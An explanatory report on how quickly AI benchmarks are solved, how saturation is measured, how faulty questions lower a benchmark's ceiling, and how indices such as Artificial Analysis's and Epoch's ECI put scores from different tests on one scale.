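It is fairer to compare how long errors take to halve. The halving time was about seven months on Video-MMMU (January to November 2025), about a year on LVBench (2024 to August 2026) and about 16 months on Video-MME (launch to February 2026). Progress on video has therefore ranged from about as fast as on ImageNet in its best years to about two and a half times as fast. These estimates are rough because they rest on a few scores, most of which developers measured themselves, using different numbers of frames.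 ImageNet's organisers, by contrast, scored every entry on the same secret test.

Song and colleagues counted 605 video benchmarks from the past five years, but results for frontier models are harder to find. Google DeepMind recommends Gemini 3.7 Flash for "complex video reasoning", but only one of the 18 benchmarks in its model card, LVBench, tests video understanding. Collections of results can overstate how many exist. AI Stats lists the same 84.8% on Video-MME for three Google models, but its notes show that it copied the figure from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the other two. An assessor who wants to know whether a new model can follow a recorded laboratory procedure may find only one published video score, supplied by the model's developer.

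## How fast have language benchmarks been solved?

Published scores are much easier to find for language models than for video models, because text questions cost little to run and mark. Since 2018, researchers have used a series of well-known language benchmarks, usually introducing a new one when the best models neared the maximum score on the previous one.

### From grammar to graduate science

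Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind published GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) in April 2018. It averages a model's scores on nine tasks that need little specialist knowledge, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. The best model at launch scored about 70. Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman later measured a human baseline of 87.1. They gave online workers brief training and took the majority answer of five people for each question. A Microsoft model passed the human baseline in June 2019.

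Most of the same researchers had already published a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. They kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six others, including one in which a model picks the more plausible cause of an event. Models initially scored 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people. Google's T5 reached 88.9 within six months, but closing the remaining gap took until January 2021, when models from Microsoft and Google passed the human score almost simultaneously.

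GLUE and SuperGLUE require little knowledge beyond what an ordinary adult has. Models had much further to rise on MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects and on which GPT-3 scored 43.9%. In December 2023, Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, just above the estimated expert score of 89.8%. But Gemini Ultra reached that score by generating 32 answers to each question and usually taking the most common one. With a single answer per question, it scored 83.7%. Because the expert score is an estimate and some of MMLU's official answers are wrong, nobody can say exactly when models overtook experts.

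Hendrycks and several colleagues followed MMLU with MATH in March 2021. It has 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions, and a model has to produce each answer rather than choose from a list. The best model at launch solved 6.9%. Six university students also tried 20 problems, with an hour to finish and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8 (40%), and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 (90%). Google's Minerva passed 40% in June 2022. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro adapted to mathematics passed 90% in May 2024, with another model picking the best of 256 attempts at each problem. The medallist's score has a standard error of about 7 points because it comes from only 20 problems, so the date when a model passed it is uncertain as well.

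GPQA, from November 2023, contains hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in a question's field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite having web access and spending more than half an hour on a typical question. GPT-4 got 39%.

Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates, who scored 69.7%, and its o1 model scored 77.3% in September 2024, ten months after GPQA's launch. The experts who had checked the questions for GPQA's makers scored higher, at about 81%, partly because the subset favours questions on which experts agreed with the answer key. Models took 13 months from launch to match that higher score. Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy test, along with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and a 500-problem subset of MATH.

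### Tests designed to last

By late 2024, leading models were hard to tell apart on the older mathematics tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore worked with more than 60 mathematicians on FrontierMath, a set of 300 unpublished problems in three tiers of difficulty, which range from hard undergraduate or olympiad problems to research questions for an early doctoral student. When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest tier might take AI several years to solve.

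FrontierMath has no sound human baseline. In 2025 Epoch AI gave 23 of the problems to eight teams of mathematicians and scientists for four and a half hours. The average team solved 19% of them, and 35% were solved by at least one team. The sample was small and the time limit was tight. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days.

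Humanity's Last Exam came out two months after FrontierMath and covers far more subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the journal version of the exam's paper, cites MMLU scores above 90% as the reason for creating the exam.

Phan and colleagues offered prizes from a $500,000 pool for questions that leading models failed. They received more than 70,000 submissions. The models failed about 13,000 of these, which went on to human review, so this filter removed more than 80% of the submissions.

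The filter is also more likely to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 submissions had a wrong key. Nearly all of those 2,100 questions would pass, and they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 that passed. Human reviewers then have to find them in subjects that few people know well.

Many errors remained in Humanity's Last Exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and repaired the exam, then ran eight leading models on both versions. The models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the repaired version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up roughly a quarter of the exam.

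The best score on the exam's official leaderboard in autumn 2026 was 54.8%, more than 8 points above the next model's. Models have also become less overconfident. The leaderboard compares each model's stated confidence with its accuracy. The typical gap between the two was above 80 points for most models at launch, but it is 39 for the current leader and 20 for the runner-up.

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. In the October 2026 results from Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. The top two models both get 78% on the reasoning questions, but on the knowledge questions Claude Opus 5.5 gets only 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. These scores aren't comparable with the firm's earlier ones, which covered only the original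 exam's text questions, because HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images.

### Months to human level

The table shows the time from a benchmark's launch to the first published score above the human baseline, even if the model generated many answers per question. GLUE and SuperGLUE scores are averages across tasks, with a maximum of 100.

| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Human baseline | Baseline passed | Months | Later high score |
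|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | 87.1 (online workers) | June 2019 | 14 | 91.3 (2022) |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 (mostly online workers) | January 2021 | 20 | 91.3 (2022) |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 89.8% (estimate for experts) | December 2023 | 39 | 92.3% (September 2024) |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | 40% (one student) | June 2022 | 15 | – |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | 90% (one medallist) | May 2024 | 38 | 97.9% (January 2025) |
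| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | about 39% | 69.7% (experts with doctorates) | September 2024 | 10 | 94.3% (February 2026) |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | under 2% | none for the full set | – | – | 50% (March 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.0% | none | – | – | 54.8% (autumn 2026) |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | none | – | – | 97.6% (September 2026) |

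The 50% figure for FrontierMath's first three tiers is surely out of date, because newer models solve almost all of the harder Tier 4. Humanity's Last Exam has no human baseline, and it isn't clear what a good one would be. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, and any one of them would probably get most of the others' wrong. A team with an expert in every subject might do very well, but nobody has assembled one.

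### How Tier 4 went from 5% to 97.6%

Epoch AI added Tier 4 to FrontierMath in July 2025, as models improved on the first three tiers. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems. Each author typically spent several weeks on a small research project, then turned the result into a problem whose answer a computer can check. Together, the models Epoch AI had tested by then had solved only three of the problems, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't properly justified. Epoch AI wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

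Two problems are public, and scores count only the others. The published percentages correspond roughly to these numbers of solved problems:

| Model | Date | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2% | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | summer 2026 | 83.0% | 34 of 41 |
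| Claude Fable 5 | summer 2026 | 90.2% | 37 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The total changed because many of the problems contained errors. The first corrections were small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faults found in January 2026, one in the program that marked the answers and one in the wording of a problem. Fixing them gave GPT-5.2 Pro credit for two more problems, which raised its score by 4 percentage points.

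While testing its own models, OpenAI then found more errors in the benchmark than it had expected. Epoch AI began a full review, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 searched for suspicious problems and mathematicians checked the results. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure, in June, was 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43.

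Nineteen of the original 50 problems were faulty. If models got no credit on any of them, the highest possible score on the old test was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 38%, might have scored about 60% on a sound test of the same difficulty. By this rough estimate, half of the jump from 38% to 83% came from repairing the test and half from better models. The correction matters much less over the whole period, because it raises the starting score only from about 5% to 8%, which leaves a rise of about 90 points in 14 months.

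Some of that rise came from letting models use more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit per problem tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it. A model can now use up to a million tokens on one problem and run its own programs while solving it. Users can also pay for long computations, so this is a real gain in what they can get from a model, but the early and late scores come from different test conditions.

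Another possible explanation is that OpenAI had seen many of the problems. It paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, the opposite of what cheating would produce. On the first three tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of those it couldn't. Epoch AI considers neither gap statistically significant. Later scores are stronger evidence against this explanation. GPT-6 Astra missed only one private problem, so it missed at most one of those OpenAI had never seen. Anthropic had no such access, and its Claude Fable 5 still solved about 37 of the 41.

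Epoch AI declared Tier 4 of FrontierMath saturated in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved before. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own. Because FrontierMath checks only the final answer, a model that takes a shortcut can get full marks for a well-supported guess.

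*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests a separate skill, writing proofs, with 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has $300 per problem to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the four other AI systems solved none. The best score on Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems therefore fell from 97.6% to 3% within weeks because the problems had changed.

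### Do benchmarks fall ever faster?

Models have not reached human level faster on each new benchmark, contrary to a common claim. In order of launch, the benchmarks took 14, 20, 39, 38 (for the medallist's score on MATH) and 10 months. Models started furthest below people on the two tests that took longest, so it is fairer to compare how long the error rate took to halve, as with ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Fall in error rate | Time to halve |
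|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 30% to 12.9% | 11 months |
| SuperGLUE | 28.5% to 10.2% | 13 months |
| MMLU | 56.1% to 10.2% | 16 months |
| MATH | 93.1% to 10% | 12 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 61% to 30.3% | 10 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 92% to 45.2% | about 20 months |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 95% to 2.4% | about 3 months |

For the first five tests, the calculation stops at the human baseline. Their errors halved about once a year from 2018 to 2024, with no clear trend in the pace. This was slightly faster than on ImageNet in its best years. Since 2025 the pace has varied widely between tests. Errors on Tier 4 halved about four times as fast as on the older benchmarks, while errors on Humanity's Last Exam halved more slowly. Faulty questions explain part of the slow pace on the exam. If its true ceiling is 80%, the gap between the best score and the ceiling halved about every 14 months, close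 to the older rate.

Another possible reason, suggested by the two kinds of question in HLE-Diamond, is that a model with more computing time can check its reasoning and try another approach, but can't work out an obscure fact it never learned. Tier 4 consists entirely of reasoning problems, whereas many of the exam's questions are about specialist facts. Progress since 2025 may therefore have sped up a great deal in mathematics but much less in recalling facts.

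Starting scores fell from about 70 on GLUE to single digits on the newest tests in the table, which suggests that researchers now publish tests when models are further from solving them. Tests therefore don't seem to be solved faster just because models start closer to solving them. But low starting scores are weaker evidence for tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, which filter out questions that models can already answer, because the remaining questions may be only slightly too hard for models.

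Models do score near the top of a few tests from the start. When Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the five best models already got 96% to 98% of its simple questions right on a single attempt. The test is meant to measure reliability, and these models average 85.8% when they have to get all four versions of a question right. Even that is close to the score of about 89% (0.97⁴) that a model with 97% accuracy would get if its mistakes fell at random.

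Lists of solved benchmarks are also biased towards short intervals because they leave out tests that models still fail. A test from January 2025 can appear on a list made in December 2026 only if models solved it within 23 months, while a test from 2018 could have taken eight years to solve. Such a list would show shrinking intervals even if progress had never sped up.

Older tests that lasted a long time are also easy to forget. Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011. A model has to decide what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Programs did little better than guessing for years and reached 90% only in 2019. No model did well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles from 2019, until OpenAI's o3 in December 2024.

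The ARC-AGI series is also some of the best evidence that intervals have shortened. Its third version, a set of simple games without instructions, came out in March 2026, when leading models scored below 1%. About six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. The versions differ too much to compare five years directly with six months, but models started far below people on both.

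An evaluator can't tell from the first scores how long a new test will stay useful. Scores on Tier 4 started at about 5%, and the test stayed useful for 14 months. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started at 8%, and after more than 20 months the test still separated the leading model from the rest.

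## How can one tell that a benchmark is used up, and what replaces it?

Researchers call a used-up benchmark saturated, but they define the term differently. Some use it once models match the human baseline. Matching that baseline is a poor sign that a test has stopped being useful. ImageNet, for example, still measured clear gains in the two years after programs passed its human error rate.

Others mean that scores are close to the ceiling, the highest score a benchmark allows in practice. The ceiling is usually unknown, so people often substitute a round number. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated if more than half of the tested models score above 80%. Under this rule, a benchmark can no longer count as saturated after someone adds a few weak models to the comparison. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems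 with testing language models, argues that no raw score works as a threshold for every benchmark.

For someone comparing models, the most useful sign that a benchmark is used up is that the best models' scores can no longer be reliably distinguished. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the ceiling, and stagnated if they are indistinguishable but score well below it. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again, as the Winograd Schema Challenge did once better language models arrived, but a saturated one can't recover this way because scores have no room left to rise.

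### A formula for saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1. It compares the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce.

The calculation starts with the standard error of a score *s*, √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*ₑ). This is the usual formula with an effective test size *n*ₑ in place of the number of questions *n*. Akhtar and colleagues set *n*ₑ = *n*^0.5, so a test with 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. They did this because a few of their benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions. Using *n* itself would make the standard errors of these benchmarks so small that they would almost never count as saturated.

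The standard error of the gap between the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best score *s*₅ combines the errors of both:

SE = √(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*n*ₑ + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*n*ₑ)

Dividing the gap by this error gives *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, and the index is *S* = exp(−*R*²). If the five best models tie, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, *S* falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when *S* is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

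Suppose the best model scores 92% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 89%. Their values of *s*(1 − *s*) are 0.0736 and 0.0979, which sum to 0.1715. Dividing by 31.6, the square root of 1,000, and then taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points. The 3-point gap is 0.41 times the standard error, so *R* is 0.41 and *S* = exp(−0.17), or about 0.85, which is high. If all 1,000 questions count, the standard error is only 1.3 points, *R* is 2.3 and *S* is about 0.005, which is very low.

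The same scores can therefore mean that a benchmark is nearly used up or that it works well, depending on an exponent that Akhtar and colleagues chose as a compromise rather than estimated from data. Some discount is reasonable, because many benchmarks contain near-duplicate questions and scores also vary with the wording of instructions. But the formula also treats the two models as if they had answered different questions, when they take the same test. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so comparing the models question by question can detect smaller differences.

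The table shows five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as examples. The last column gives the index, recalculated from their figures with every question counted.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index at full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
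| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | near 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | near 0 |

MATH-500 is clearly saturated, since its five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Yet at full test size its saturation would still be labelled "low", with an *R* of 1.4. By the usual statistical standard, two models are indistinguishable if *R* is below 1.96, but the label "high" requires an *R* below about 0.6. A benchmark can therefore fail to separate the best models and still not count as highly saturated.

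LiveBench is the only one of the five with a high index either way, but its best models scored only about 79%, so it is stagnated rather than saturated. The index doesn't distinguish the two because it uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling, and by that standard every benchmark has reached its ceiling. A high index can therefore be misleading. On GPQA Diamond, the five best scores that Akhtar and colleagues list range from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives an index of at least 0.8, but the best score then rose to 94.3% by February 2026, removing more than half of the remaining errors.

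Other researchers have already adopted the index. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) extends it to seven writing benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues warn that the error formula suits scores averaged over a fixed set of questions, and that ratings by a judge need a different formula.

### What surveys of many benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 text benchmarks, most of which appear in at least five reports from major developers, and found high or very high saturation in 29. This count depends heavily on the index's settings. Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stay in the same category when the index uses full test sizes, and about half do when it uses the top three models instead of the top five. The order of the benchmarks changes much less, with rank correlations of about 0.9. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are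 closest to being used up than of how many are.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Of those up to two years old, 43% had a high index, compared with 55% of those older than five years. That trend isn't statistically significant by itself, but in a model that included many properties, age and having few questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The result for size is partly built into the formula, which gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores. Making tests larger is still useful advice for designers, since a larger test can measure smaller differences.

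The study found no benefit from private test sets, but only four of its 60 benchmarks had them. If two out of four private tests were saturated, the true rate for such tests could be between about 7% and 93%, so the study can't rule out even a large benefit. There is still reason to expect any benefit to be small, because hiding questions prevents models from memorising the answers but doesn't make the questions harder for a more capable model. Almost all of FrontierMath's Tier 4 was private, and it lasted 14 months.

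For an earlier survey, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results for 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that tracked published scores. Only 654 had enough successive record scores for the researchers to classify how they rose over time. Some of these benchmarks use several performance measures, so there were 1,079 curves in all. About 43% of the curves rose fairly steadily, 35% rose early and then flattened, and 22% stayed nearly flat before a sudden jump.

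A curve can flatten because scores have reached the ceiling, methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest. It can also look flat because records are missing. Ott and colleagues estimate that the website captured only about a third of record results, but this estimate is rough because it is based on 14 papers.

Old benchmarks are hard to judge once developers stop reporting scores on them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores in the developers' reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. It cautions that saturation is not the only possible reason, since developers may also leave out a benchmark to save money or to present a model favourably.

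Overseers have reason to be wary of a flat score, because some scores have jumped after a long flat period. Even if the best score on a test of a dangerous skill has stayed near 20% for two years, the next model may do much better.

### Why the ceiling is often below 100%

A perfect model can't score 100% if some of the official answers are wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had fourteen experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects for unclear wording, a wrong official answer, several correct choices, or no correct choice. After adjusting for the size of each subject, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

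In virology, 57% of the checked questions had a fault. Many faults across the benchmark seem to have arisen when its makers copied questions from other sources. In some chemistry questions that ran over several lines, part of the question became choice A and the original choice D was lost. Other faults are harder to explain, such as a logic question where (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, though both mean the same thing.

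If a share *e* of the questions is faulty, and a perfect model still matches the official answer on a share *g* of those, its score will be 1 − *e*(1 − *g*), which is the benchmark's ceiling. For MMLU, the ceiling is 93.5% if the model never matches the official answer on faulty questions, and about 95% if it matches on a quarter of them by luck. A model that scores 92.3% is therefore one to three points below the ceiling, though almost eight points below 100%.

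A score above the ceiling would suggest that a model had memorised the official answers. Gema and colleagues found possible signs of this in law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. But a model may also misread an unclear question in the same way as the person who wrote the answer.

They also found that removing faulty questions changes which models look best. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, rose from 57% to 93% and from 16th place to first. The change in rank means little, because only three points separated first place from 16th before the removal. Another reported change, a fall in GPT-4's score on human sexuality from 91% to 43%, must be a mistake. It could happen only if at least four fifths of the questions were faulty, a far larger share than in virology, the worst subject.

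The ceiling is harder to find on more difficult tests, because fewer people can check the answers. *HLE-Verified* accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam unchanged, revised 1,143, and couldn't determine whether the other 689 were sound.

### Ways to replace a used-up test

The most common replacement is a set of harder questions written by experts. These questions need to be checked, as well as filtered to remove those that models can already answer. Before Phan and colleagues settled on the final 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam in April 2025, they ran a bounty programme for people who found errors. They also compared models' answers with and without web search. When a model answered a question correctly only with search, a person checked the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find online.

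Many newer tests are private, which makes cheating harder but also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Gema and colleagues could audit MMLU because anyone can download it. The full review of FrontierMath began only after OpenAI, one of the few outsiders with access to many of the problems, noticed errors.

Another approach is to keep adding questions. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a website where people try to write questions that a current model gets wrong. The writer sees the model's answer at once, and other people check that the question is sound. After each round, researchers can train a better model on the new questions and use it as the target for the next round.

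In the four language tasks on the platform at launch, people fooled the models in 33% to 44% of their attempts. One task was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage. Models that scored above 90% on standard tests of this skill scored no higher than 50% on the questions from the task's second and third rounds. *Dynatask* (2022) extended the platform so that other researchers could set up their own tasks.

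How often people fool a model depends on their skill as well as the model's. The rate can fall because the model has improved or because the question writers have run out of ideas. In an earlier project, ordinary online workers succeeded less than one time in ten in the later rounds, and Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to do much better. Questions written to fool a model can also differ from those people normally ask. They cost more too, at about $1.00 each in the earlier project, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two ordinary datasets.

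Scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable, so Kiela and colleagues recommend testing new models on all earlier rounds and on good fixed tests, much as programmers keep running old software tests after writing new ones.

New questions don't necessarily make a test harder. LiveBench gets regular updates so that models can't have seen the questions in training, but it still had the highest index of the five benchmarks in the table. Dynabench adds difficulty because its writers look for questions that current models fail.

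Unsolved problems leave plenty of room for improvement and have no published solutions for a model to memorise, but they may do little to distinguish between models at first. On *FrontierMath Erdős*, four of the five AI systems tied at zero, so the benchmark was close to stagnation at launch.

Testers can also keep the same tasks and mark them more strictly. AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 office tasks such as updating records in several business applications, gives partial credit for unfinished work. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% when Artificial Analysis added the test to its index in September 2026, but completed every objective on only 41.6% of the tasks. The lower figure leaves more room for progress and is more relevant to a user who needs the whole job done.

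### An index that kept changing

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on several benchmarks. The firm revised it repeatedly in 2026 as models improved.

| Version | Launch in 2026 | Main tests removed or replaced | Weight on private tests | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | – | 50 |
| 4.1 | June | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard | 20% | 60 |
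| 4.2 | September | GPQA Diamond | 40% | – |
| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 2.1, a banking test | 45% | 53 |
| 5.0 | October | Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode, GDPval-AA, AA-LCR | 60% | 58 |

The three tests that Artificial Analysis dropped from its index in January had long featured in AI companies' marketing, according to VentureBeat. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the three highest scores it lists are 89.8%, 89.5% and 89.5%, and two of these come from the same model at different settings. With the new tests, the top score on the index fell from 73 to 50, The Decoder reported.

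In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer separated frontier models well enough. The firm said it would keep running IFBench on new models, so the test can still show whether a model has become worse at this skill. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated and brought forward changes planned for version 5 because models were improving quickly.

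These revisions make it misleading to compare scores from different versions. The same model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 in August and 51 on version 4.3 in September. The software that marks the answers can also affect scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to newer marking models and updated one test in August, most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points. By comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by one point on version 5.

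Version 5 combines several of the methods for replacing used-up tests. Artificial Analysis added FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of programming tasks, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests whether models can do scientific research on a computer. It also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond.

The firm filtered easy questions out of CritPt, a test of research-level physics. Seven frontier models had solved 30 of the 70 questions in all five attempts, so the index now uses only the other 40. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on these and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both also solved the 30 easy questions, their scores on the full set would be about 84% and 78%. Filtering widens the gap from about 6 points to 11, but the difference is still only four or five questions. Filtering saves money and makes the scores easier to read, but it adds no information about which model is better.

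Many of the new tests are small. According to the Artificial Analysis methodology, six of the nine tests in version 5 have 132 tasks or fewer, and these six make up 70% of the index. Cost is one likely reason, since halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting costs about $10 per task.

FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks, and its four best scores at launch were 46%, 42%, 42% and 42%. The formula from Akhtar and colleagues gives these scores a saturation index of about 0.96, or "very high". But more than half of the tasks remain unsolved, so the test is far from used up. Anyone deciding whether to retire a benchmark needs to look at how far the top scores are from the maximum, as well as the gap between models.

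Changing the tests can also distort comparisons that matter for policy. The gap between the leader and the best model that Artificial Analysis classes as open-weight grew from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5. New models came out between the two versions, so the change in tests may explain only part of this. The comparison also counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer had not yet released its parameters. The best model that people could download was 26 points behind the leader. A government that wants to know whether open-weight models are catching up would have to compare old and new models on the same version of the index.

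## How are results from different tests put on one scale?

In 2024, the best models scored above 90% on MATH but under 2% on FrontierMath. A chart that joined the two tests would show a sharp drop, even though the models were improving. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate, so tracking a longer trend requires estimating how much harder each new test is than the old one.

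One big test for all models wouldn't solve the problem. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a test with 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test detects small differences between models near that level but is useless for much weaker or stronger ones. If they range from easy to hard, the test covers more models, but its results are noisier because it has fewer questions at each level.

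Two methods are meant to show the trend in AI capabilities over a long period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the scores of many models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people.

### Ability, difficulty and slope

The ECI's method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study that Google DeepMind funded and helped to write. It gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

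score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the logistic function, which rises in an S-shape from 0% to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1.5 and a difficulty of 1, a model with an ability of 1 scores 50%. Models with abilities of 2, 3 and 4 score about 82%, 95% and 99%. If ability rises by one unit a year, the score rises by 32 points in the first year, 13 in the second and 4 in the third. Anyone who looked only at the scores would think progress was slowing.

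The error rates in this example are 50%, 18%, 5% and 1%. Near the ceiling, each extra unit of ability divides the errors by almost the same number, about 4.5, so errors halve at regular intervals if progress is steady. At the same rate of progress, errors take about twice as long to halve on a benchmark with half the slope. Differences in slope may therefore explain some of the variation in halving times among image, video and language benchmarks.

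Slopes differ a lot between real benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the current index, but raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more points of ability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. WeirdML should therefore stay useful for longer, although it is worse at separating models of similar ability.

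### Linking models that never took the same test

Suppose an old model scores 82% on the benchmark in the example, so its ability is 2. It scores 18% on a new benchmark with the same slope, so the formula gives the new benchmark a difficulty of 3. A newer model scores 82% on the new benchmark, so its ability is 4. Nobody has tested the newer model on the old benchmark, but the formula predicts that it would score 99%.

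In practice the slopes are unknown too, so a single linking model isn't enough. Ho and colleagues estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values whose predicted scores best matched the real ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these do little to link the tests.

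The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores, adjusted for differences between benchmarks, are between 10% and 90%, the range where scores distinguish models best.

The scores alone don't determine where zero falls on the scale or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a large test modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande.

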